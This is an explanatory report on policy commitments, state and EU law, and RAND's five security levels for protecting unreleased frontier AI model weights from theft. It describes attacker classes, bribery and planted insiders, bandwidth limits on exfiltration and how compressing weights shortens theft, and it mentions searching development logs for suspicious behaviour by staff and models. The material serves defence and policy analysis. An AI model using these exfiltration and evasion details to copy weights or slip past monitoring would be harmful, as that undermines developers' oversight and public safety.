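# Securing unreleased model weights as a norm for frontier AI developers

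## What developers promised in 2023 and 2024, and what became law

Since 2023, leading AI developers have promised governments that they will secure unreleased model weights. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, which together encode everything it can do. The promise covers frontier models, roughly those that match or exceed the most capable of their time, and developers are supposed to guard the weights against their own staff as well as outside thieves. The commitment first appeared as one line in a White House document, then almost unchanged in an international pledge made in Seoul, and has since appeared in state law.

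### Why a copy is enough

People who use a commercial model send text to the developer's servers, which run it through the weights and return an answer. Because users don't have the weights themselves, the developer can check who they are, filter questions and answers, keep logs and close accounts. These controls are separate from the weights, so anyone who has the files, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines without them. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a copy of the weights retains that training. But whoever has the copy can usually undo the refusals with a fairly small amount of extra training, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

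The weight files are also small, despite how much they cost to make. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running a frontier model requires expensive hardware, so the most likely thieves are states and well-funded groups, though they could then share the files more widely.

Model weights are "unreleased" if the developer has not published them, whether only staff can use the model or millions of people pay for access to it. The weights of an open-weight model are released, meaning anyone may download them.

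In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect, and within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. There was no sign of a break-in. Meta had given the files to approved outsiders, and only one of them, or someone close to one, had to pass the files on. The leak therefore looks like a case of insider threat, the risk that someone with authorized access steals or leaks the weights.

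LLaMA was a modest model, and it is hard to point to much harm from its leak. A leak of the models that developers now keep in-house could do more. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The companies had told the US government, and they described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. But they are moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of plan.

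They wanted to test such abilities before release to leave time to deal with any problems they found. That head start depends on keeping the weights secure. A thief with a copy could look for the same weaknesses during the same months, without the developer's monitoring. American adversaries would probably want a copy, since the National Security Agency had revealed that they are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

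### Commitment 3 of the White House text

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, published by the White House as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments. In the third, the companies promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, discusses this attention to weights alongside warnings from American officials that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models.

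Companies are to treat the weights as core intellectual property, especially with regard to cybersecurity and insider threats. This is a natural way to get a company's attention, but it bases the weights' importance on their value to the business. If a thief uses a stolen model against hospitals or banks, most of the loss falls on people who own no part of the developer, so a company that protects its weights only as much as its own finances justify will protect them too little.

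They are also to limit access to people whose job function requires it. This is the most concrete of the duties, since a company either has such a rule or doesn't. But the company still decides whose job requires access, and many people in a research laboratory could make a case that theirs does.

The insider threat detection program has to be "robust" and consistent with the protections the company gives its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. The standard therefore depends on the company's own practice, so a company with weak security has promised less protection for its weights than one with strong security.

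Finally, companies must store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release. The words "work with" matter because secure storage alone is not enough. A model that serves customers has to be loaded into the memory of many machines at once, and researchers need to run experiments on it. The paragraph does not specify which environments are appropriate.

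The scope clause narrows the commitments considerably. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. Read literally, this excluded GPT-4, even though OpenAI had not published its weights and few if any models were more valuable to steal in July 2023. The mismatch arises because "released" in the scope clause means available to use, while "unreleased" in commitment 3 describes weights.

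It is also unclear whether "current" always refers to July 2023 or moves with the industry. On the fixed reading, every serious model since then is in scope. On the moving one, a model drops out once it or an equally capable model is released, even though its weights are as worth stealing as before. The fixed reading fits the clause's purpose much better, but LLaMA would have fallen outside the clause on either reading.

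The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations.

In September 2023 the White House added eight more companies: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. In its announcement, it called weights the most essential part of an AI system, and the companies agreed that it was vital to release them only intentionally and after considering the security risks. Ee and O'Brien had already pointed out that the July commitments gave no details of how a company should decide to publish weights intentionally. Developers of open-weight models could therefore sign them too.

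### Seoul, May 2024

The second pledge came on 21 May 2024, when sixteen organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of them, the original seven plus Cohere and IBM, had already signed in Washington, where almost all the signatories were American. The newcomers were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. The UK government later added more organisations to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), most recently in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

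The Seoul signatories repeated the 2023 heading on weights word for word, but they put it in the preamble rather than in the numbered paragraphs that carry the new obligations. The preamble affirms "current best practices" that match the eight White House commitments. The signatories left out the 2023 explanatory paragraph, so the Seoul text does not limit access to people whose jobs require it, or call for a detection program or a secure environment. An organisation that signed only in Seoul therefore promised to invest in safeguards but did not commit to any specific one.

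The Seoul commitments add their new requirements through safety frameworks, the policies in which developers tie their safeguards to how dangerous their models are. Each signatory agreed to publish one by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Paragraph II requires signatories to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. Paragraph III requires them to explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds, and gives "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example of a suitable measure. Paragraph IV commits them not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

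In 2023, developers promised to protect weights because they were valuable property. The Seoul text ties protection to how dangerous the model is, so a more dangerous model should get stronger security, and inadequate security could in principle be a reason to stop. It also defines frontier AI more broadly, to include models that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them.

### What an outsider could check

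In 2024, a journalist could have checked almost none of the 2023 commitments on securing weights. Access lists, detection software and server rooms are inside the company, and companies have decent reasons not to describe them to outsiders. A publicly known theft would be evidence of failure, but not conclusive evidence, because a determined state might get through good defences. The absence of any known theft would be even weaker evidence that a signatory had kept its word, since a thief who copies files leaves the originals in place, so the theft may go unnoticed.

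Under the Seoul commitments, a journalist can check whether a signatory published a framework by the French summit and whether it discusses the security of weights. In Paragraph VII, signatories also promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments. But they may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Security arrangements fit both exceptions fairly well. Organisations should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments, but this doesn't help the journalist.

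Neither text sets a standard for judging whether security is "robust" or "appropriately secure". RAND, a research institute, proposed one in 2024 with its five security levels. Neither text provides for an auditor of weight security or a penalty for failure. The only deadline is for publishing frameworks. Companies said in 2023 that they were making the commitments immediately, but they set no date for fulfilling their promise to invest.

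### The American state laws

In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators credited the major developers with making voluntary frameworks an industry best practice, but complained that not all developers reported consistently enough. Since January 2026 the state has therefore required every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with such a framework. This applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with over 10^26 computing operations. The framework must cover ten subjects. One of them, worded much like the developers' 2023 promise, is the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

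The law still doesn't set a required level of security. According to an analysis of an earlier draft, written for a California State Assembly committee, the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But developers must follow the frameworks they write. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes materially false statements about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The state can therefore enforce a company's own description of its weight security, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep that description vague. Developers may redact the published version to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

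Outsiders can hardly see any better than before whether the security practices exist, but some employees are now better placed to report when they don't. California protects employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation when they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the attorney general. A security engineer in such a post who knows that the access controls described in the company's framework don't exist can therefore report it. Because the practices are hidden inside companies, this protection may turn out to matter more than the fine.

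The incident reporting rule is much weaker than it looks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration (copying them out without permission), counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would not have to report under this provision if a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly. Securities law might oblige a listed company to tell its investors about a serious breach, but that rule exists to protect shareholders.

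JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act counted a compromise of model weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Legislators then rewrote the act to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The rewritten version, printed as the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same condition of death or bodily injury as SB 53, and its clause on unreleased weights matches California's word for word.

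New York's law still differs in some ways. Developers must describe their practices "in detail", report incidents within 72 hours, and face penalties of up to $3 million for each violation after the first. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication, so the state could later require more disclosure about weights without a new statute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement.

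A company could argue that these laws ended its 2023 commitments, but the argument is fairly weak. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the state clauses cover the same issue in nearly the same words. But the White House referred to regulations without specifying whose, and no state clause contains the rule on access or the detection program.

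### The European code

European Union rules are more substantive. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for them, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) offers a way to show that they have. Signing the code is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may demonstrate compliance by other means, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect.

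Commitment 6 of the code deals with unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. A signatory first defines a "Security Goal", which names the kinds of attacker its defences should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The signatory then adopts the measures in an appendix, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* mentions several of these measures: a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds the weights, a bar on copying them to unmanaged devices, and inspections of data centres for unauthorised people or equipment. These measures are specific enough for an inspector to check, unlike the phrase "appropriately secure".

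Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on how its measures meet the security goal. The report covers how far those measures align with outside guidance, of which the code gives RAND's report on securing model weights as an example, and includes any available reviews by independent security experts. It is unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The security duties apply throughout a model's life, but the report is due only when the model goes on the market, so a company might never have to report on a model it keeps for internal use.

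Providers need not protect a model under Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is sensible, since a thief gains little from a model worse than a free one. But it also means that the commitment covers fewer models each time another company releases a stronger open-weight model.

### The 2026 accord

The latest promise to a government seems to leave out the security of model weights. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page document. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an independent external auditor, and a committee of the board. Under the first layer, companies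 should prevent their models from hacking into other people's systems, but the article does not mention theft of the models themselves.

This is a pity, because the accord calls for outside auditors and, since 3 December, has had deadlines, both of which the earlier pledges lacked. The task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, called a "nonbinding accord". The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The Chinese financial site 中财网, in *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), also lists a roadmap of technical controls, due by the end of the year, that covers cybersecurity and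 biosecurity. Weight security could still be included in that roadmap or in the January standards. If it isn't, the auditors could do everything required of them under the accord without checking who can copy the weights.

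## RAND's five security levels

The White House and Seoul texts let companies decide what "robust" security means. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) offered a common scale. It sorts possible thieves into five classes and sets out what a developer would probably need to stop each one. A company can use the scale to tell a government that its weights are safe from criminal gangs but not from a determined state, which is more useful than calling them secure.

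RAND looked only at the theft of weights, partly because weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Weight files are large, and most people who work with a model never need to read them in full. A model's architecture, the design of its network, is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. Nearly half came from companies that would have to pay for the measures. That probably made the proposals more practical, but it may also have biased them towards what companies thought they could bear.

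### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes "operational capacity" categories and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each security level is meant to stop the class with the same number and every class below it, so SL3 should stop OC1 through OC3.

| Class | Typical attacker | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
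| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary business | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
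| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency can carry out both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. A developer's exposure to OC5 rather than OC4 depends largely on how badly a state wants its model, so a developer that needs only SL4 today could need SL5 if its next training run produces a much better model.

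Insiders are an awkward fit for OC3, which also covers cybercrime syndicates. A disgruntled researcher may have no money and little hacking skill, but already has the access that a syndicate would spend months trying to get. RAND grouped the two because stopping either requires a similar investment, although only some of the measures are the same.

### How a score becomes a requirement

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover fairly ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI systems; eavesdropping and other ways into hard-to-reach networks; physical entry, including a military takeover of the building; compromised suppliers; and the recruitment or coercion of staff.

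Most of these vectors have a documented history. RAND included a vector if its researchers found a real case, if several experts vouched for non-public cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

The experts then helped to score every vector for every class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with only SL1 protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, and the attacker may still need several more steps to steal them. The scores are less precise than they look, because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, some gave no numbers, and RAND chose the scores based on what it judged to be the centre of opinion.

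A defence against an attack vector belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Training an agent and getting them hired scores 1 for OC1 through OC3 and 3 for OC4, so specific defences against it start at SL4. RAND used this rule as a starting point and adjusted the levels over several rounds of discussion with the experts.

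The cut-off is more lenient on defenders than it sounds. A vector with a 15 percent chance of success scores 1 and so counts as infeasible, but if ten groups each tried it independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 80 percent. RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the odds, but each score describes a single operation. This matters most at the lower levels, where there are many attackers.

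Eight attack vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. They include planting employees, using an investment or partnership as leverage over the company, and building a hidden weakness into the products that control access. A security team that has only dealt with criminals may never have had to consider any of these.

RAND gives good reasons to think that its scores understate the danger from states. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. Estimates based on published cases therefore miss most of the evidence on the strongest attackers.

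### From SL1 to SL5

The levels are cumulative, and the cost rises steeply from one to the next.

**SL1** should stop amateurs. The company restricts access to the weights, logs who uses them, encrypts them and requires staff to use two-factor authentication. The security team can be one person. Most companies that use modern cloud services get much of this with little effort.

**SL2** should stop professionals looking for an easy target. Staff keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, and the security team either prevents stray copies or regularly searches for them. An accredited outside firm tests the defences. These measures are mostly good industry practice applied everywhere, but they don't address insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at this level. The companies that signed the White House commitments promised safeguards against insider threats, so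 on a natural reading, a company at SL2 would fall short of that promise.

**SL3** should stop crime syndicates and insiders. It is the first level with an insider threat program, which includes background checks on all employees and repeat screening every six months for those with access to the weights. Even authorized staff can no longer open the files directly, and instead work through software that makes copying difficult or in a sealed-off room. RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to make copies of the weights, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. These limits would affect researchers, because much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights.

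The European code of practice requires companies to plan for insiders and outside non-state groups, so its nearest equivalent is SL3.

**SL4** is meant to stop the ordinary operations of leading intelligence agencies. At this level, the company enforces the most important limits in hardware rather than software. Cables or other components physically cap how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. RAND also calls for confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of itself. The security team grows to about 100 people and can veto product decisions, and the company vets its investors. Screening for staff with direct access to the weights follows the example of the US program for people who handle nuclear weapons. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the storage requirements, which is a problem for developers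 that rent their computers.

**SL5** is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, though RAND defines it more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. Training and much of the research take place on a network with no connection to the outside world, and at most 50 gigabytes of data may leave it each month. Nobody works with the system alone, and the company gives bodyguards or similar protection to senior officials and people with sensitive access. To serve customers, the company would keep the weights in tamper-proof devices that can run the model but cannot output the weights, though RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

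RAND also counts independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if every other layer has failed. SL3 has two, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. Testers examine each layer separately, and if one fails they treat the whole system as having failed. Higher levels have more layers because the strongest attackers probably know of several software flaws that nobody else has discovered, and could use a different one against each layer.

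### How long a copy takes

A hypothetical example shows why RAND emphasizes output limits. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second. At one megabyte a second, copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting output to perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. A full copy would then take 20 years, and the weights would no longer be worth stealing by the time it was finished.

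These times are too optimistic, because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. A version that stores each weight less precisely takes up less space and can still perform well. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual one, which in this example cuts 20 years to two. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compression could shorten a theft from months to days. A developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest version worth stealing rather than on the size of its own files.

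The limit applies to legitimate traffic too. Five percent of two terabytes a year is about three kilobytes a second, or roughly 500 words of English. That would be enough for a research group but not for a data centre that serves millions of customers.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. Their views probably depended largely on which use they had in mind, because a tight limit is far more practical for a model that only staff can use than for a commercial service.

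Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell sharply, for example to the low tens. Others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND proposes giving many people restricted ways to use the weights and very few people the power to copy them. This seems sensible, since the danger comes from copying. But it relies on the restricting software having no serious flaws, and a capable attacker would look for such flaws.

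The experts disagreed most about the highest security levels. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and differed over details of SL3. Some believed SL3 was already enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. These are opposite views of what states can do, but both imply that a company would waste its money on SL5.

Public evidence cannot establish whether SL4 and SL5 would stop the state attackers they are designed to stop. States keep their best operations secret, and no developer had built an SL5 system for anyone to attack. The lower levels are based on decades of experience with ordinary hacking, but SL4 and SL5 are informed guesses, so a company that adopts them does not know how much they will reduce its risk.

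The experts agreed more firmly about insiders, whom they generally saw as a significant risk that deserved serious effort. They also agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, although in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for everyday use on AI chips.

### What the levels cannot settle

RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Nobody certifies companies at SL3, so a company that claims to be at that level is giving its own opinion, perhaps a well-founded one, that it meets a long list of measures that RAND invites it to adapt.

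RAND also does not specify which level a given model needs. A developer can use the scale to estimate what it would take to stop a crime syndicate, but not to decide whether stopping a syndicate is enough. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer makes that decision when it writes its safety framework.

A company cannot reach a level by offsetting weak security in one area with strong security in another. Excellent software security does not stop a bribed engineer from stealing the weights, and an attacker who finds one forgotten copy on a poorly protected server can bypass every other defense. Someone who hears that a company has "most of SL4" should therefore ask what is missing, because an attacker may be able to exploit that gap.

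The scores also date from 2024. RAND measures attackers by their people, time and money, and warns that the feasibility of some attack vectors could change substantially. AI agents that do part of a hacker's work would let a small group achieve more on the same budget. The measures listed under SL3 may then no longer stop all the attackers they were meant to.

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time because no company could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It expected that some of the required measures would take years to develop, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to put all of them in place.

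### Preparing for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to shorten that wait. The aim is for developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Government specialists, data centre operators and security staff from frontier developers helped with the preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026).

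The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it can't quickly put up a building that blocks radio signals. Chips are harder still, because chip makers settle security features years before a product ships. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Existing commercial chips fall short of this, and a developer that waits until it needs such features will ask for them too late.

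In the proposed design, the weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only software that the company has tested and signed, and hardware limits the data that can leave it. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media. The proposal acknowledges that this might rule out training one model across several distant sites, which would be a serious drawback for a company with data centres in different regions.

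Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid the conflict between isolation and serving customers, because their main case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose best model is valuable for its use inside the company. Isolation is much less of a drawback for such a developer. The draft would be little help to a company that wanted to sell access to the same model, because the network it describes has no parts that the public can reach.

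The draft also leaves open whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign agent, or whether governments would have to take part. That is a large gap in a plan for stopping top-priority state operations. The draft proposes five grades of staff vetting as the best that companies can do alone, and requires two people to authorize critical operations on the weights.

### Protecting the recipe as well

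An attacker who can't steal a model's weights might instead steal the knowledge of how to make them. In July 2026, RAND extended its scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. It identified 44 attack vectors, most carried over from the 2024 report, and proposed five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker.

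A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but only as that one model. Using a stolen training method requires computers, data and engineers, but a rival that has them could apply the method to every model it builds afterwards. The states most able to steal from a frontier developer may well be among those best able to use its methods.

Insights are also much harder to contain. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a researcher can give one away in a short conversation at a party. Output limits don't prevent this. The six new vectors therefore include coaxing information out of staff, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and former employees taking their knowledge elsewhere.

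Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose dividing up knowledge as the main defence, so that few people hold all of it. At the second level, teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments, the fourth separates them with encryption, and the fifth bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That last rule would be hard on researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The fifth level also bans remote work on protected insights, restricts travel and provides for living quarters on site.

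A company can choose different levels for its weights and its insights, such as the fourth for weights and the second for insights. The 2023 and 2024 promises would allow this, since their security clauses mention weights but not insights. But the more easily a rival can rebuild a model from stolen insights, the less a developer gains by securing the weights.

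## How developers measure up

People who say that AI companies' security falls short may mean that the companies have broken their pledges, that they fall below one of RAND's security levels, or that they protect their weights less well than the danger of their models requires. Any of these can be true without the others. A company that spends heavily on security has kept its promise to "invest" even if it only reaches SL2, and a company at SL3 may be secure enough if no attacker capable of beating SL3 wants its model. RAND doesn't say which level a model needs, so anyone who argues that a company's security is inadequate because its level is low also needs a premise about who would try to steal the model and what they could do with it.

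### What companies have disclosed about their pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had made public two years after the first pledges, using a rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60 percent each. Scores for weight security were far lower, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

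These scores measure disclosure rather than security. A company with excellent defences would score zero if it disclosed nothing about them, and some secrecy is reasonable. But the five companies that scored above zero averaged a little over half marks, so companies can evidently disclose something useful about weight security. For example, a company could publish the number of people who can copy its weights without helping a thief much.

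Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the commitments, which were often vague and included no way to monitor companies or inform the public. That seems right, since a promise to invest in safeguards is almost impossible to break if it gives no amount or date. The scores show that most companies had given the public little reason to believe they were keeping their word, not that they had broken it.

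Anthropic has since disclosed more. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 report has an appendix on weight security. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the appendix's ten controls, including a cap on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to the weights, a rule that only approved programs may run, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. These fit the 2023 duties to limit access and to work in a secure environment. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so readers can't tell where the weak points are.

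### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its account in The Jerusalem Post (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*).

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences, made the same criticism on the record. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, quotes her as saying the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state as capable as China.

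Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the assessments' precision, because whether a company is at SL3 depends on internal details such as who can copy the weights, and an outsider can hardly tell SL3 from slightly below it. But assessors without access could also be too generous, since they would miss hidden weaknesses as well as strengths.

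Anthropic's own description of its security also suggests roughly the same level. The company currently grades its protections as ASL-3 on a separate scale, which differs from RAND's SL3. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard of stopping those last two groups.

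Anthropic's own account of its security leaves out state attackers, which rules out SL4. It also leaves out sophisticated insiders, which casts doubt on SL3, because that level is supposed to stop insiders. Rosen is therefore probably right that Anthropic is not fully at SL3, though much depends on who counts as sophisticated.

There is less public evidence about OpenAI's security. Anthropic's remark about other developers covers OpenAI, but Anthropic has no more access to OpenAI's systems than RAND has to Anthropic's. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis in an online newsletter, also places frontier companies in general at about SL3. Several observers have reached similar estimates, but none has published an inspection that would show whether they are right.

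### Whether SL3 is enough

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) quotes her as saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Her argument is hard for the companies to dismiss, because a company that tells governments its models could be catastrophic in the wrong hands can't easily claim that SL3 is enough. But the mismatch doesn't show which security level would be enough, and spending is a poor measure of security.

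Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The July 2026 version recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It recommends the same level once models can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams.

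Anthropic commits to less in the company column. For the weapons threshold, it will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it will fund ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It does not promise SL4 in either case.

If Anthropic's models have crossed either threshold, its security falls short of its own recommendation. Whether they have is a matter of judgement. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. When tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, waiting until it has clearly crossed before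 starting on stronger security is risky, especially as much of the work above SL3 involves hardware and buildings.

SL3 may be about right for some dangers. Much of the worry about known chemical and biological weapons is that a model would give small groups abilities they lack, and SL3 should keep out most groups without a state behind them. A state that can mount an OC4 operation usually has its own scientists, so a stolen model would help it less. This reasoning applies less well to hacking or automated AI research, where a capable state could gain a great deal. It also assumes that the state would not share the weights or lose them to someone else.

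Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. It is adding computers from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than defences, which also helps attackers. As Anthropic and other companies check customers more carefully and make it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs (distillation), people who want an unrestricted model have fewer alternatives to stealing the weights. A company that makes its paid service safer may therefore also need to protect its weights better.

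### What the safety frameworks promise

Other developers have also avoided firm promises above SL3. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended about SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it. Google addressed these recommendations to the whole industry, arguing that they would protect society only if other developers followed them too.

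OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required several kinds of security control for models with "high" capability, but did not tie them to a RAND level. The framework also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Meta's framework of February 2025 was weaker still. For models in its highest risk category, Meta promised to prevent theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Strong security is expensive, so this exception could excuse Meta from much of it.

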